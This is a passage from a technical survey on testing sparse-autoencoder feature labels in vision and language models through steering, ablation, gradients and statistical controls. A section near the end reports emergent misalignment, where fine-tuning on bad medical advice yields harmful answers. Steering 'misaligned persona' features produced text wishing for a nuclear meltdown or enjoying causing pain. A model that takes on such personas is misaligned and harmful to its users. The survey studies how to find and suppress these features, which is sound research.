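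The main test has no control pictures edited along random directions, so it can't show how much of the benefit from interventions is specific to the feature. Such pictures would help separate the feature's effect from changes the decoder tends to make whatever the direction of the edit.

### A score for predicting activation

The test scores an intervention by how much it helps the evaluator predict which inputs activate a feature. A feature whose input-side and output-side labels differ could therefore score badly even if the intervention worked perfectly. For the language-model feature that fires on business competition and promotes talk of war, evidence about war would be accurate but would not help much in predicting which of two business articles activates the feature. A high score can support an input-side label, but it doesn't confirm a causal label, and a low score doesn't refute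 one.

A test could instead ask the evaluator to predict the effect of an intervention. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two squares in a picture would change a unit's activation more if covered. They found no evidence that a widely used kind of synthetic image helped people more than simpler alternatives. This task only tests whether people understand what causes the unit to activate. To test a label that describes a feature's effect on the output, the evaluator would have to predict how editing the feature changes the model's answer.

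The features Gu and colleagues tested were also relatively favourable. They excluded background features, which often fire in a different place from their cause, and features that fire very often. They also required each remaining feature to have five pairs with a strong contrast.

### Testing labels on a model's decisions

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to test claims about how features affect a model's output. A user selects part of a photograph, and the tool shows the top examples for features active there. The user proposes a label for a feature, then suppresses that feature and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected from the label.

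In one case, a classifier built on CLIP identified a blue jay. The top examples for a feature active on the bird's wing suggested the label "blue feathers", and suppressing that feature changed the answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. A switch to a bird that lacks the labelled property is better evidence for the label than a wrong answer alone, which could have come from general damage to the vector. Similarly, suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

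They also tested a program that uses vectors from DINOv2 to assign a category to each patch. Suppressing a "sand" feature changed the categories in the sandy area to "earth, ground" and "water", with little effect elsewhere. Suppressing a "car" feature removed both the cars and a van from the program's output for a street scene, so "car" may be too narrow a label.

These tests are based on the decisions of a system that uses the vectors, so they don't depend on an image decoder. But they are hand-picked demonstrations with no reported success rate, and Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding features to manipulate still takes manual exploration.

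### Writing labels from interventions

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used interventions to write the labels. They gave a blank white image to a model that combines an image encoder with a language model, added one feature's decoder direction at every patch, and prompted the model to describe the image. They compared these labels with labels written from five top examples with heatmaps, and with labels the model wrote from those examples while the feature was steered.

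A label's score was how often a picture that an image generator made from the label activated the feature more than a random photograph did, with 50% expected by chance.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 67.5% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Top examples with heatmaps | 79.1% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Both together | 83.8% | 90.8% | 83.3% |

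Steering added useful information to the top examples but did worse alone. The score again measures activation, so it doesn't measure whether the steering labels better described the features' effects. In a check on 1,000 features, labels from random directions of the same size scored 43.9%, compared with 69.1% for the real features. This control, which the picture-editing study lacks, shows that the benefit depends on the particular direction.

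The two methods can also be used to check each other, because labels from top examples tended to score higher when the steering label for the same feature had a similar meaning.

Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features where the two methods' labels differed most in how well they matched the active region. The steering label often described the background when the label from the top examples described an animal. For one feature, the top examples gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering described branches and berries. For Gemma 3, this mismatch occurred with 125 features when the top examples had heatmaps, but only 23 when masks hid everything outside the active patches. The researchers treat the animal labels as mistakes, but some may be partly right, since a feature can fire on the surroundings because an animal is present.

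Like an image decoder, the language model can also add content that doesn't come from the feature. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B the blank image without steering any feature, it described a stylized bird in flight. The smaller 4B and 12B versions correctly described a white space, although the 27B version wrote better labels overall.

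## Why activation data cannot fix the effect of an intervention

Better labels and larger samples could fix some mismatches between a feature's label and its effects, but not all. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data recorded while a model runs normally don't, in general, determine what an intervention will do, because an intervention can put the model into internal states that normal inputs never produce.

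### The first-order effect of an edit

Let **x** be the model's activity vector on a prompt and F(**x**) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient **g**(**x**) lists how fast F rises as each number in **x** rises. An intervention adds an edit **e**(**x**) to the vector. Its first-order effect is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

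Suppose the edit is (0.1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1) on one prompt and (1, 3) on another. The dot products of the edit with the gradients are 0.2 and 0.1, so the first-order effect is their average, 0.15. For a small edit, this is very close to the average change in the output. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, whereas ablation makes a larger edit when the feature's activation is higher.

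The average can hide variation between prompts. A feature that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest has a first-order effect of zero. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts.

### Models that agree on every natural input

A small example shows why activation data can't determine this quantity. Suppose an activity vector has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal on natural inputs. Three prompts give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which all lie on one line. A feature has activation x₁ and decoder direction (1, 0). The later layers compute

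$$F(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 + x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

where c is a fixed number that the researcher doesn't know. On natural inputs the last term is zero, so c makes no difference to the output. Steering the feature with a coefficient of 1 moves the vector off the line and changes the output by 1 + c.

| Value of c | Outputs on the three prompts | Change in output from steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 | +5 |
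| 0 | 2, 4, 6 | +1 |
| −1 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 |
| −3 | 2, 4, 6 | −2 |

All four models have the same activations, the same top examples and a perfect correlation between activation and output, but the same edit raises the output in two models, leaves it unchanged in one and lowers it in the last. By contrast, the edit (1, 1) stays on the line and raises the output by 2 in every model.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If the average edit isn't a combination of the directions in which natural activity vectors differ from one another, the data are compatible with any first-order effect, positive or negative, and with any full effect of a large edit. Like the example, the proof adds a term that is zero on all the natural inputs but has a nonzero slope along part of the edit.

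This requires the class of possible response functions to be broad enough that adding such a term to any function in the class gives another function in the class. A researcher who can narrow the class may be able to determine the effect of steering. For instance, if we knew that the later layers did not depend on x₂, c would have to be 1 and the effect would be 2. Assuming only that the gradient changes slowly doesn't help, because the added term has a constant gradient.

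Heatmaps and top examples are statistics of this kind, and they contain even less information than the theorem allows for, because they don't use the output. If a researcher randomized every layer after the SAE, the heatmaps on a fixed set of texts would stay the same. The theorem is needed to show that stronger evidence, such as a correlation between a feature's activation and the probability of the right answer, can't fix the effect of an intervention either.

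This argument extends one about classifiers in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). In their example, a bank's loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds taxes as a third input and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. If tax is always 40% of income, the new term is zero for every real applicant and no decision changes. But the gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes the classifier seem to depend almost entirely on finances. The classifier's behaviour where tax is not 40% of income is irrelevant to the bank's real applicants, but a model's behaviour away from its real activation data determines the result of steering.

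How often real edits leave the natural directions depends on how much data the researcher has. Guo and colleagues compared prompts that share a task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11. Eleven points can differ in at most ten directions, while even GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token. In all four models they studied, the median steering edit had over 99.9% of its length outside the observed directions.

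The figure mostly reflects the small groups. A large text collection might cover every direction, and then this proof would not apply. But the researcher would still have to separate the influence of thousands of numbers that tend to rise and fall together, and couldn't do that by examining one feature's activations.

Activation data can still be useful for choosing interventions, despite the theorem. Jørgensen and Hansen matched activations to forum tags and found features that mostly steered as labelled. Their success is evidence about how trained models tend to behave, which the theorem leaves out by design.

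Conversely, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different steering vectors can produce the same output when the edits are small, so an observed effect doesn't determine which direction produced it.

### Why a fitted line mispredicts the effect

A common way to predict an intervention's effect from observational data is to fit a straight line, called a linear probe, that relates the output to a feature's strength. The predicted effect is the slope times the average change the intervention makes to that strength. In the two-number example, the slope is 2 for every value of c. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect is exactly the sum of three terms.

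The Stein residual measures the error from fitting a straight line to a curved response. Suppose F = x³ and the data contain only x = −1 and x = 1. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope is 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term appears when the feature rises together with something the intervention doesn't change. When c = −1 in the earlier example, the output equals 2x₂. The probe gives a slope of 2 for the feature because x₁ and x₂ always rise together, but steering x₁ alone doesn't change the output. This term also covers edits outside the probe's input. For example, a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt predicts no change from ablating a feature that fires only on earlier tokens.

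The edit-gradient covariance matters when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most, or least, sensitive to it. Suppose F = x²/4, and x is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another. Ablation sets x to zero, so the edits are 0 and −2. The slopes of F at the original values are 0 and 1. Multiplying each edit by its slope gives 0 and −2, which average to a first-order effect of −1. The probe's slope is ½ and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts −½.

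The probe's prediction is correct for full ablation in this case. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and leaves it unchanged on the other, so the average change is −½. The first-order effect is twice as large because it treats the slope at x = 2 as constant down to zero. The three terms explain the gap between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect, but the first-order effect isn't always the one a researcher wants to predict.

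In the researchers' ablation experiments, tokens that the probe didn't read contributed the most to the gap in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, omitted variables at the last token contributed the most. The edit-gradient covariance made up 2% to 11% of the combined size of the terms.

### A top-ranked feature with almost no effect

Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". To find features relevant to prompts like this, Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature's activations help predict the output, while allowing for correlations between features. FDFI selected 39 features.

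Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the probability of the right answer only to 0.353. Ablating the feature in 23rd place raised it to 0.403, which means that this feature had been lowering it. The top-ranked feature had the smaller effect even though its edit was four times as long. It was strongly active, but the output barely changed along its decoder direction.

The gradient on the unedited prompt predicted that the log-probability would rise by 0.012 standard deviations (measured across the task) for the top-ranked feature and by 0.224 for the other. The actual rises were 0.015 and 0.201.

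The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results. Their rule allowed only cases where features picked by gradient had larger effects than features picked by FDFI. Only this case qualified, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Gradients against probes on four models

The broader tests used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE per model. The tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The researchers ablated selected features one at a time and compared both predictions with the resulting change in the log-probability of the right answer. The percentages below exclude ablations that had no effect.

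| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient predicted the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe predicted the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with actual change, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with actual change, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe gets the sign right 17% to 35% of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Much of the low score comes from missing predictions, because the probe reads only the last token and predicts exactly zero for any feature that is off there. The researchers counted these zeros as wrong.

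Probes that average a feature over the whole prompt seldom have this blind spot. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect for about 16% of features in Llama and for 34% to 54% in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, where they were not much better than chance at predicting the direction of the effect.

The gradient predicts the direction of a change better than its size, at least in the Gemma models, where the gradient's correlation with the actual change is only about 0.6.

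The researchers also steered features by small amounts. The gradient predicted the effects almost exactly, but for features chosen for their steep slopes, the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. These edits typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, too little to notice in the text, and the gradient should do well on edits this small.

Steering by an amount equal to the feature's maximum activation is a harder test and closer to what people do in practice. The gradient still had the right sign for at least 93% of features. Among the features FDFI had selected, its estimate of the effect's size was off by more than half for 4% to 24%, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, that share rose to between 65% and 74%. Templeton and colleagues used about five times the maximum when they clamped their "transit infrastructure" feature, so gradients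 would be a poor guide to many striking demonstrations of steering.

Using gradients also changes which features a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task, checking whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response to steering per unit of push. When the push equaled the maximum activation, the gradient picked the right feature in 16 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. Random choice would be right in about 3. When the push was five times the maximum, the gradient was right in only 5.

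They then ablated groups of up to ten features on prompts that the gradient method had not used for selection. Groups chosen by gradient had larger average effects than groups chosen by correlation or by the probe's slope in all 28 combinations. They had larger average effects than FDFI's groups in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage over FDFI was too uncertain to rule out chance.

None of these tests involved written labels. A feature with a large effect on the probability of "Turkish" could have any meaning, so researchers can use the gradient to find features worth testing, but not to label them.

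### How far gradients can replace interventions

A researcher who has a model's weights can compute the missing gradients. One backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives the slope of the output with respect to each number in the activity vector. Multiplying these slopes by each feature's edit estimates the effects of all features at once, a method called attribution patching. Ablating the 131,072 features of the Gemma 2 9B SAE one by one would take a separate run for each feature active on a prompt, so researchers often use gradients to shortlist features and then run real interventions on those.

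In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied when this shortcut fails. They mostly tested attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important heads was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by gradient, which would have left it off most shortlists.

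The main cause is curvature in the layers after the edited component. Zhang and Wang correct for it with a second-order term, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the edit. For a single number x and an edit e, the corrected estimate is

$$F(x+e) - F(x) \approx F'(x)\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(x)\,e^2$$

In the earlier ablation example, F = x²/4, x = 2 and e = −2. The first term is −2 and the second is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. Their sum is −1, which is exactly the true change on that prompt.

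Real networks aren't simple quadratics, and in one small model the correction overshot, raising the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. On a GPT-2 task, the same method reduced the error from 18% to 3%.

Gradients did much better for individual SAE features in GPT-2. On one task, Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 features in each of two layers, and the estimates correlated with the true effects at above 0.999. A single feature is usually a small part of the activity vector, so changing it may not move the model far enough for curvature to matter. Guo and colleagues found weaker correlations in the Gemma models, which suggests that this accuracy doesn't carry over to every model and intervention.

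Adding up single-feature estimates is riskier. For a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features. The summed gradients predicted that the probability of "Italian" would rise in both cases, but it fell in both. Estimates for single features on the same prompt were close to the true changes.

### An audit with known true features

In real language models, nobody knows the full list of features an SAE should find. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoids this problem with a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The trained model represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers.

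Each true feature has a known direction, so Bal could match it to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. A true feature is commonly counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions is at least 0.90. Bal then tested each match by ablation and steering. For ablation, the input contained only the true feature, and Bal set the matched SAE feature to zero. For steering, the true feature was absent, and Bal turned the matched SAE feature on. If the match is good, intervening on the SAE feature should change the reconstruction of its own true feature much more than the reconstruction of the others.

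The audit compared a good SAE, which had 4 features active at a time, with a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. In the first run, 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE never fired on 500 inputs containing the true feature, so ablating them did nothing. The good SAE had two such matches, both with a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

The paper's abstract gives the 17 cases as 77% of features that pass the 0.90 standard. This seems to be a mistake, because the count includes the best match for every true feature, however weak, and SAEs trained with that setting recovered only about 11% of the true features on average. A second run, with different trained weights, gives fairer rates. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 matches passed the standard, and 3 of those 18 (17%) never fired. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) again never fired, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

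The perfect matches that never fire occur because the toy model stored some pairs of true features in opposite directions along the same line, which saves space when the two rarely occur together. The SAE learned one feature for each such line. Suppose true feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−1, 0), and the SAE feature's encoder weights and decoder direction are both (1, 0). When A is present, the encoder sum is 1 and the feature fires. When B is present, the sum is −1, and since activations can't be negative, the feature stays off.

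Ablating the SAE feature therefore has no effect on B, but steering it with a negative coefficient does. In one real pair, the SAE feature fired on every input with the first true feature and never on inputs with the second. Steering it negatively raised the second feature's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Across the five such pairs in the two SAEs, this ratio ranged from 143 to 310. Someone monitoring this SAE feature would miss B completely, even though they could control B very precisely by steering it.

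The SDXL Turbo feature that adds blue or orange, depending on the sign of the intervention, may be a similar case.

Bal's first steering code would have missed this result. It matched features by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which is reasonable for finding the right line, but it then always steered in the positive direction. In one check, the matched direction pointed opposite to the true feature, with a weight of −0.82. Steering in the positive direction pushed the target output below zero, and the model's final ReLU replaced the negative value with zero. The measured effect was therefore exactly 0.0, even though the feature did have an effect.

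The automatic tests caught the error, and Bal's published tool now requires the sign for every steering test. The tool also reports how often the feature fired, because an ablation effect of zero can mean either that the feature was off or that it was on but made no difference.

The toy results come from one training run per SAE in the final audit, with true features tested one at a time, so the rates shouldn't be applied to language models. Bal also tried the method on a published GPT-2 SAE with 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography. The true directions in GPT-2 are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between prompts that mention the concept and prompts that don't, and lowered the similarity standard to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match that met this standard, and one of those matches never fired. With so few cases, the true rate of matches that never fire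 could be anywhere from below 1% to about 58%.

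## Procedures that require several checks before a feature is named

Activation data can't show what an intervention will do, so some researchers now test a label's claims about inputs and outputs separately and set the criteria for passing before they see the results. A feature can then be given only the part of the label that passed.

### Three tests on a neutrino detector's data

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, applied such a procedure to PolarBERT. This model learned from simulated events in IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. For each event, it reads the light pulses from the sensors and produces one summary vector of 256 numbers, which a small network called a head uses to estimate the neutrino's direction of origin. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features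 on these vectors. Each event has only one vector, so there are no heatmaps. But concepts such as brightness can be measured exactly here, so no language model has to judge whether a label fits.

The association test measures how well a feature separates events with a concept from events without it. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that the feature is more active on a random event with the concept than on a random event without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the pass mark was 0.75.

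The selectivity test repeats this after matching the two groups of events on properties such as pulse count, total light and true direction. If a feature seemed to track the concept only because it tracks one of these properties, its score should fall back towards 0.5.

For causal relevance, the researchers set the feature to zero and measure the change T in the head's output. They compare it with the changes from removing each of 20 control features with similar firing rates:

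$$z = \frac{T - \text{mean}(T_{\text{controls}})}{\text{standard deviation}(T_{\text{controls}})}$$

A feature passed for the direction head only if removing it raised the error by at least 0.05° on events with the concept, with a z of at least 2. The difference between the effects of removal on events with and without the concept also needed a z of at least 2. The researchers used separate events to train the SAE, find candidates, confirm them and run the interventions.

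They list 13 leading candidates, seven for "clean" events and six for events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector doesn't fully digitize and which are more often noise. Only features 640 and 195 reached 0.75, and both held up after matching. Feature 1006 reached only 0.70 but also held up, so they kept it as a secondary result. They rejected nine others and treated feature 973 separately. The table shows these four features and one of the rejected ones.

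| Feature | Concept tested | Concept's frequency in the top 1% of activations, relative to normal | AUROC | AUROC after matching | Rise in direction error when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean events | 15.4× | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.03° |
| 1006 | Clean events | 14.9× | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02° |
| 195 | Auxiliary events | 7.1× | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00° |
| 973 | Clean events | 2.1× | 0.56 | 0.56 | 13.5° |
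| 946 | Clean events | 15.2× | 0.60 | 0.51 | Not reported |

Feature 946 looks almost as good as feature 640 from top examples alone, but after matching it does no better than chance. The association test also gives low scores to features that fire rarely. A feature that fires on 20% of the events with its concept and on no others scores only 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A pass mark of 0.75 therefore rejects any feature that fires on fewer than half of the events with its concept, however specific it is.

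Features 640 and 195 failed only the causal test, while feature 1006 failed both the association test and the causal test. Removing feature 640 raised the direction error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Replacing the whole summary vector with its average changed the estimate by 56°. Removing 194 features that respond to clean events also made no difference, so redundancy among them is unlikely to explain the failed causal tests. Copying activations from clean events into auxiliary ones, or from auxiliary events into clean ones, also left the direction unchanged.

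Feature 973 had the opposite result. Its average activation rises with brightness, but it barely separates individual bright events from dim ones, so it failed the selectivity test. Removing it still badly damaged the direction estimate. Turning it up also damaged the estimate, so the head doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. The procedure reserves interventions for features that pass the earlier tests, so a team that followed it strictly would have missed this effect.

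The researchers then trained a second head on the same vectors to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be. Removing feature 640 raised this predicted error by roughly a third, and its counterparts in three other SAEs also passed the causal test. Feature 195 passed only in the first SAE. Its counterparts in two others had effects too small to pass, and the fourth SAE had no counterpart. An output-side label has to name the output the feature affects, since feature 640 affects one head and not the other.

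An experiment on the events themselves further supports the input-side labels. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses raised feature 195 and lowered feature 640, as expected from their labels.

In language models, too, association does not guarantee causal relevance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 features from two Pythia models, each paired with a token that came next unusually often when the feature fired. Ablation hurt predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions for 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Labels written from the input would probably do worse, because the labels tested here already concerned the next token.

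Control features can also expose faults in the judging. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), language models judged that text generated while steering a random feature expressed "confusion" in six of seven runs, because the text was incoherent.

### Testing thousands of features at once

A search through many features will find some associations by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 1,638 of them. Repeating the test on the flagged features with new data, as in the neutrino study, would reduce that to about 82.

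Another remedy is a stricter significance threshold. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) searched 24,576 GPT-2 features for ones associated with failure on a task, using the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. To keep that chance below 5%, the strongest association would need a p-value below about two in a million (0.05/24,576). The paper used this correction because a person then reads the description of every selected feature. It also ablated the top feature to test whether the association was causal.

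Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used Model-X knockoffs, a method that tolerates a set share of false positives in order to find more features. It gives every feature a synthetic twin, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the answer. A feature passes if it is enough of an improvement on its twin. The procedure had five steps:

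1. Run the small model Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512 without using the sentiment marks.
3. Fit one regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 features and knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero.
4. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its feature's weight:

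$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

5. Select features with W at or above the smallest threshold t that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W \ge t} \le 0.1$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −0.158 therefore estimates how many passed the threshold of 0.158 by chance. Of the 512 features, 129 (25%) passed. At most 11 can have been at or below −0.158, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio from (1 + 11)/129 = 0.093 to above the limit of 0.1.

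The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these particular 129 features could be false positives. The paper's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold when the sample is too small or when another feature carries the same information and receives the weight in the regression. The 32,256 features dropped in the first step were never tested.

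The guarantee also depends on how closely the knockoffs resemble real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero. One selected feature is active on only 5% of sentences, while its knockoff would be nonzero on nearly all of them. The real error rate could therefore differ from 10%. A simple test would be to shuffle the sentiment marks and check whether any features still pass.

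Even perfect knockoffs would provide no evidence about causes. The regression predicts people's ratings of reviews and doesn't use Pythia's output, so a selected feature may have no effect on what the model writes. Enkhbayar acknowledges that selection shows only association, and Guo and colleagues cite the paper as an example of controlling errors without testing the effect of an intervention. The method also doesn't label the features it selects. A feature for the word "terrible" and one for praise of actors could both pass.

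### Finding features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, linked this to features for "misaligned personas". In the forum post *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

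They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and calculated how its average activation vector changed. Then they ranked 131,072 features by how closely each one's decoder direction matched this change and kept the top 200. This selects features by direction, and a feature can have the right direction without firing, as in Bal's toy model. Bal also found that a few decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

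To label the features, Arditi and Chen collected top examples from a million chats and other texts, and Claude described each feature from 16 of them. They also steered each feature while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet. Using this evidence, they chose ten features per model by hand.

One Llama feature has top examples that are requests for the model to play an evil character without rules, and steering it produced text expressing a wish for a nuclear meltdown. Another fires just before a discriminatory statement, for instance on the opening quotation mark. A heatmap would show this position, which supports a label about the text that follows. A Qwen feature fires on descriptions of torture, and steering it produced first-person statements about enjoying causing pain. The label "sadism" depends on that steering result, because the top examples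 support only "descriptions of cruelty".

Finally, they ablated the ten features together in each fine-tuned model. Misaligned answers became much less common, though they didn't disappear, and the text stayed coherent. Each claim in the post rests on different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning moved the model towards these features | Average activity before and after | The features also rose, though less, after training on good medical advice |
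| A feature fires on requests for an evil character | Top examples | They cover only the strongest activations |
| Its direction can produce malicious answers | Steering | The two-option score also rewards a feature that simply favours answer "A" |
| The misalignment depends partly on the ten features | Ablation of all ten | The post gives no comparison with ablating ten other features, and no result for each feature alone |

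The ten features were chosen partly for their steering effects, so their success at steering doesn't independently confirm their labels. The selection was fairly stable. When the fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 Llama features appeared every time, including all ten.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often features chosen by this kind of label cause misalignment. In four models, they took the features whose activations had shifted most, chose 126 of them mainly by label and steered each one. Only 25 (20%) induced misalignment while keeping at least 90% of answers coherent, and the size of a feature's shift didn't predict its effect.

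The labels were still informative. In three of the models, the researchers steered 50 random features from the same shifted group. On average, each feature's misalignment rate peaked at 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by label.

Turning a feature up and turning it down also test different things. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the features that induced the most misalignment didn't reliably remove it from misaligned models. Turning up features that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked better. Turning up one labelled "safety consent warning" reduced misaligned answers from a fine-tuned Qwen from 20.7% to 2.5%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports several features of this kind.

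### An untested proposal to sort features first

Labels can also fail at the start of a procedure. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 forum post, tested labels for 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B. One set of labels came from each feature's top five examples, and another from a tool that describes activity vectors in words. Claude then tried to use the labels to pick out each feature's 6th to 15th ranked examples when they were mixed with other text. Its accuracy was close to chance with both sets.

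One feature's top three examples are about selling on the website Redbubble. The fourth appears to come from a honey shop, the seventh is a note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an article about an Indian bandit. A label based on only the first few could hardly predict the others.

The author concedes that the split between the top five and the next ten was inadequate. Labels score much better in other studies, such as the one by Korznikov and colleagues, so the result probably reflects this small experiment more than labels in general.

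The post goes on to propose sorting features into four groups before labelling them. A program would compare the text around the strongest activation in each top example:

- **Input** features have similar text up to the activating token, such as "Dallas".
- **Output** features have similar text after it, such as the name of a capital city.
- **Cross** features show a pattern only when the text before and after is read together.
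- **Obscure** features show no pattern in either.

One untested proposal is to label input and output features with a method that needs little compute, label cross features with a stronger language model, and have people examine the obscure ones. This would probably help with features like the one Paulo and colleagues found, which fires wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next. But "output" here describes what followed in existing text, so an intervention would still be needed to show that the feature makes the model write such words. The sorting also relies on top examples, and the Redbubble feature could be put in a different group depending on how many of them the program uses.

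### Wording a label to fit the evidence

When the evidence conflicts, the most useful next test depends on which results disagree. For example, an intervention that seems to do nothing may need a finer measurement. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating 15 GPT-2 features that help the model choose the right name reduced its accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%. But the average gap between the scores for the right and wrong names fell from 3.71 to 3.33, so the features did contribute.

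Even when all the checks agree, the result may hold for only one SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether matched features from two SAEs have the same effect when ablated. At one layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 strongly matched pairs failed the test. None of 4,608 randomly matched pairs passed in any setting, so a pass is good evidence that an effect carries over.

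The table suggests a next step and a cautious label for four common patterns, using features from earlier sections as examples.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, examples and intervention all agree | The feature tracks the concept and promotes it, or something that usually accompanies the concept explains all three | Try near misses, measure sensitivity on new inputs and repeat the intervention with a second SAE | "Fires on Arabic script and promotes it at the strengths tested" |
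| Heatmap and examples agree, but the intervention does nothing | Other features carry the same information, this output doesn't use the feature, the change was too small, or the context was unsuitable | Ablate related features together, measure scores as well as final answers, and test other outputs and contexts | "Fires on the left border of the main object; no clear effect on the picture found" |
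| The intervention works, but the examples look unrelated | The feature fires on one concept and promotes another, it fires wherever a certain word is likely next, or strong steering damages the text | Compare with matched random directions, lower the coefficient, and read weaker examples and the text after each activation | "Promotes words about reputation; no simple description of its inputs" |
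| Heatmap and examples conflict | Attention moved information from elsewhere, several things share the same patches, or the feature responds to unrelated things | Use input attribution, remove the suspected cause, and read examples from every activation level | "Fires on background floor in a picture with spilled pills; cause not confirmed" |
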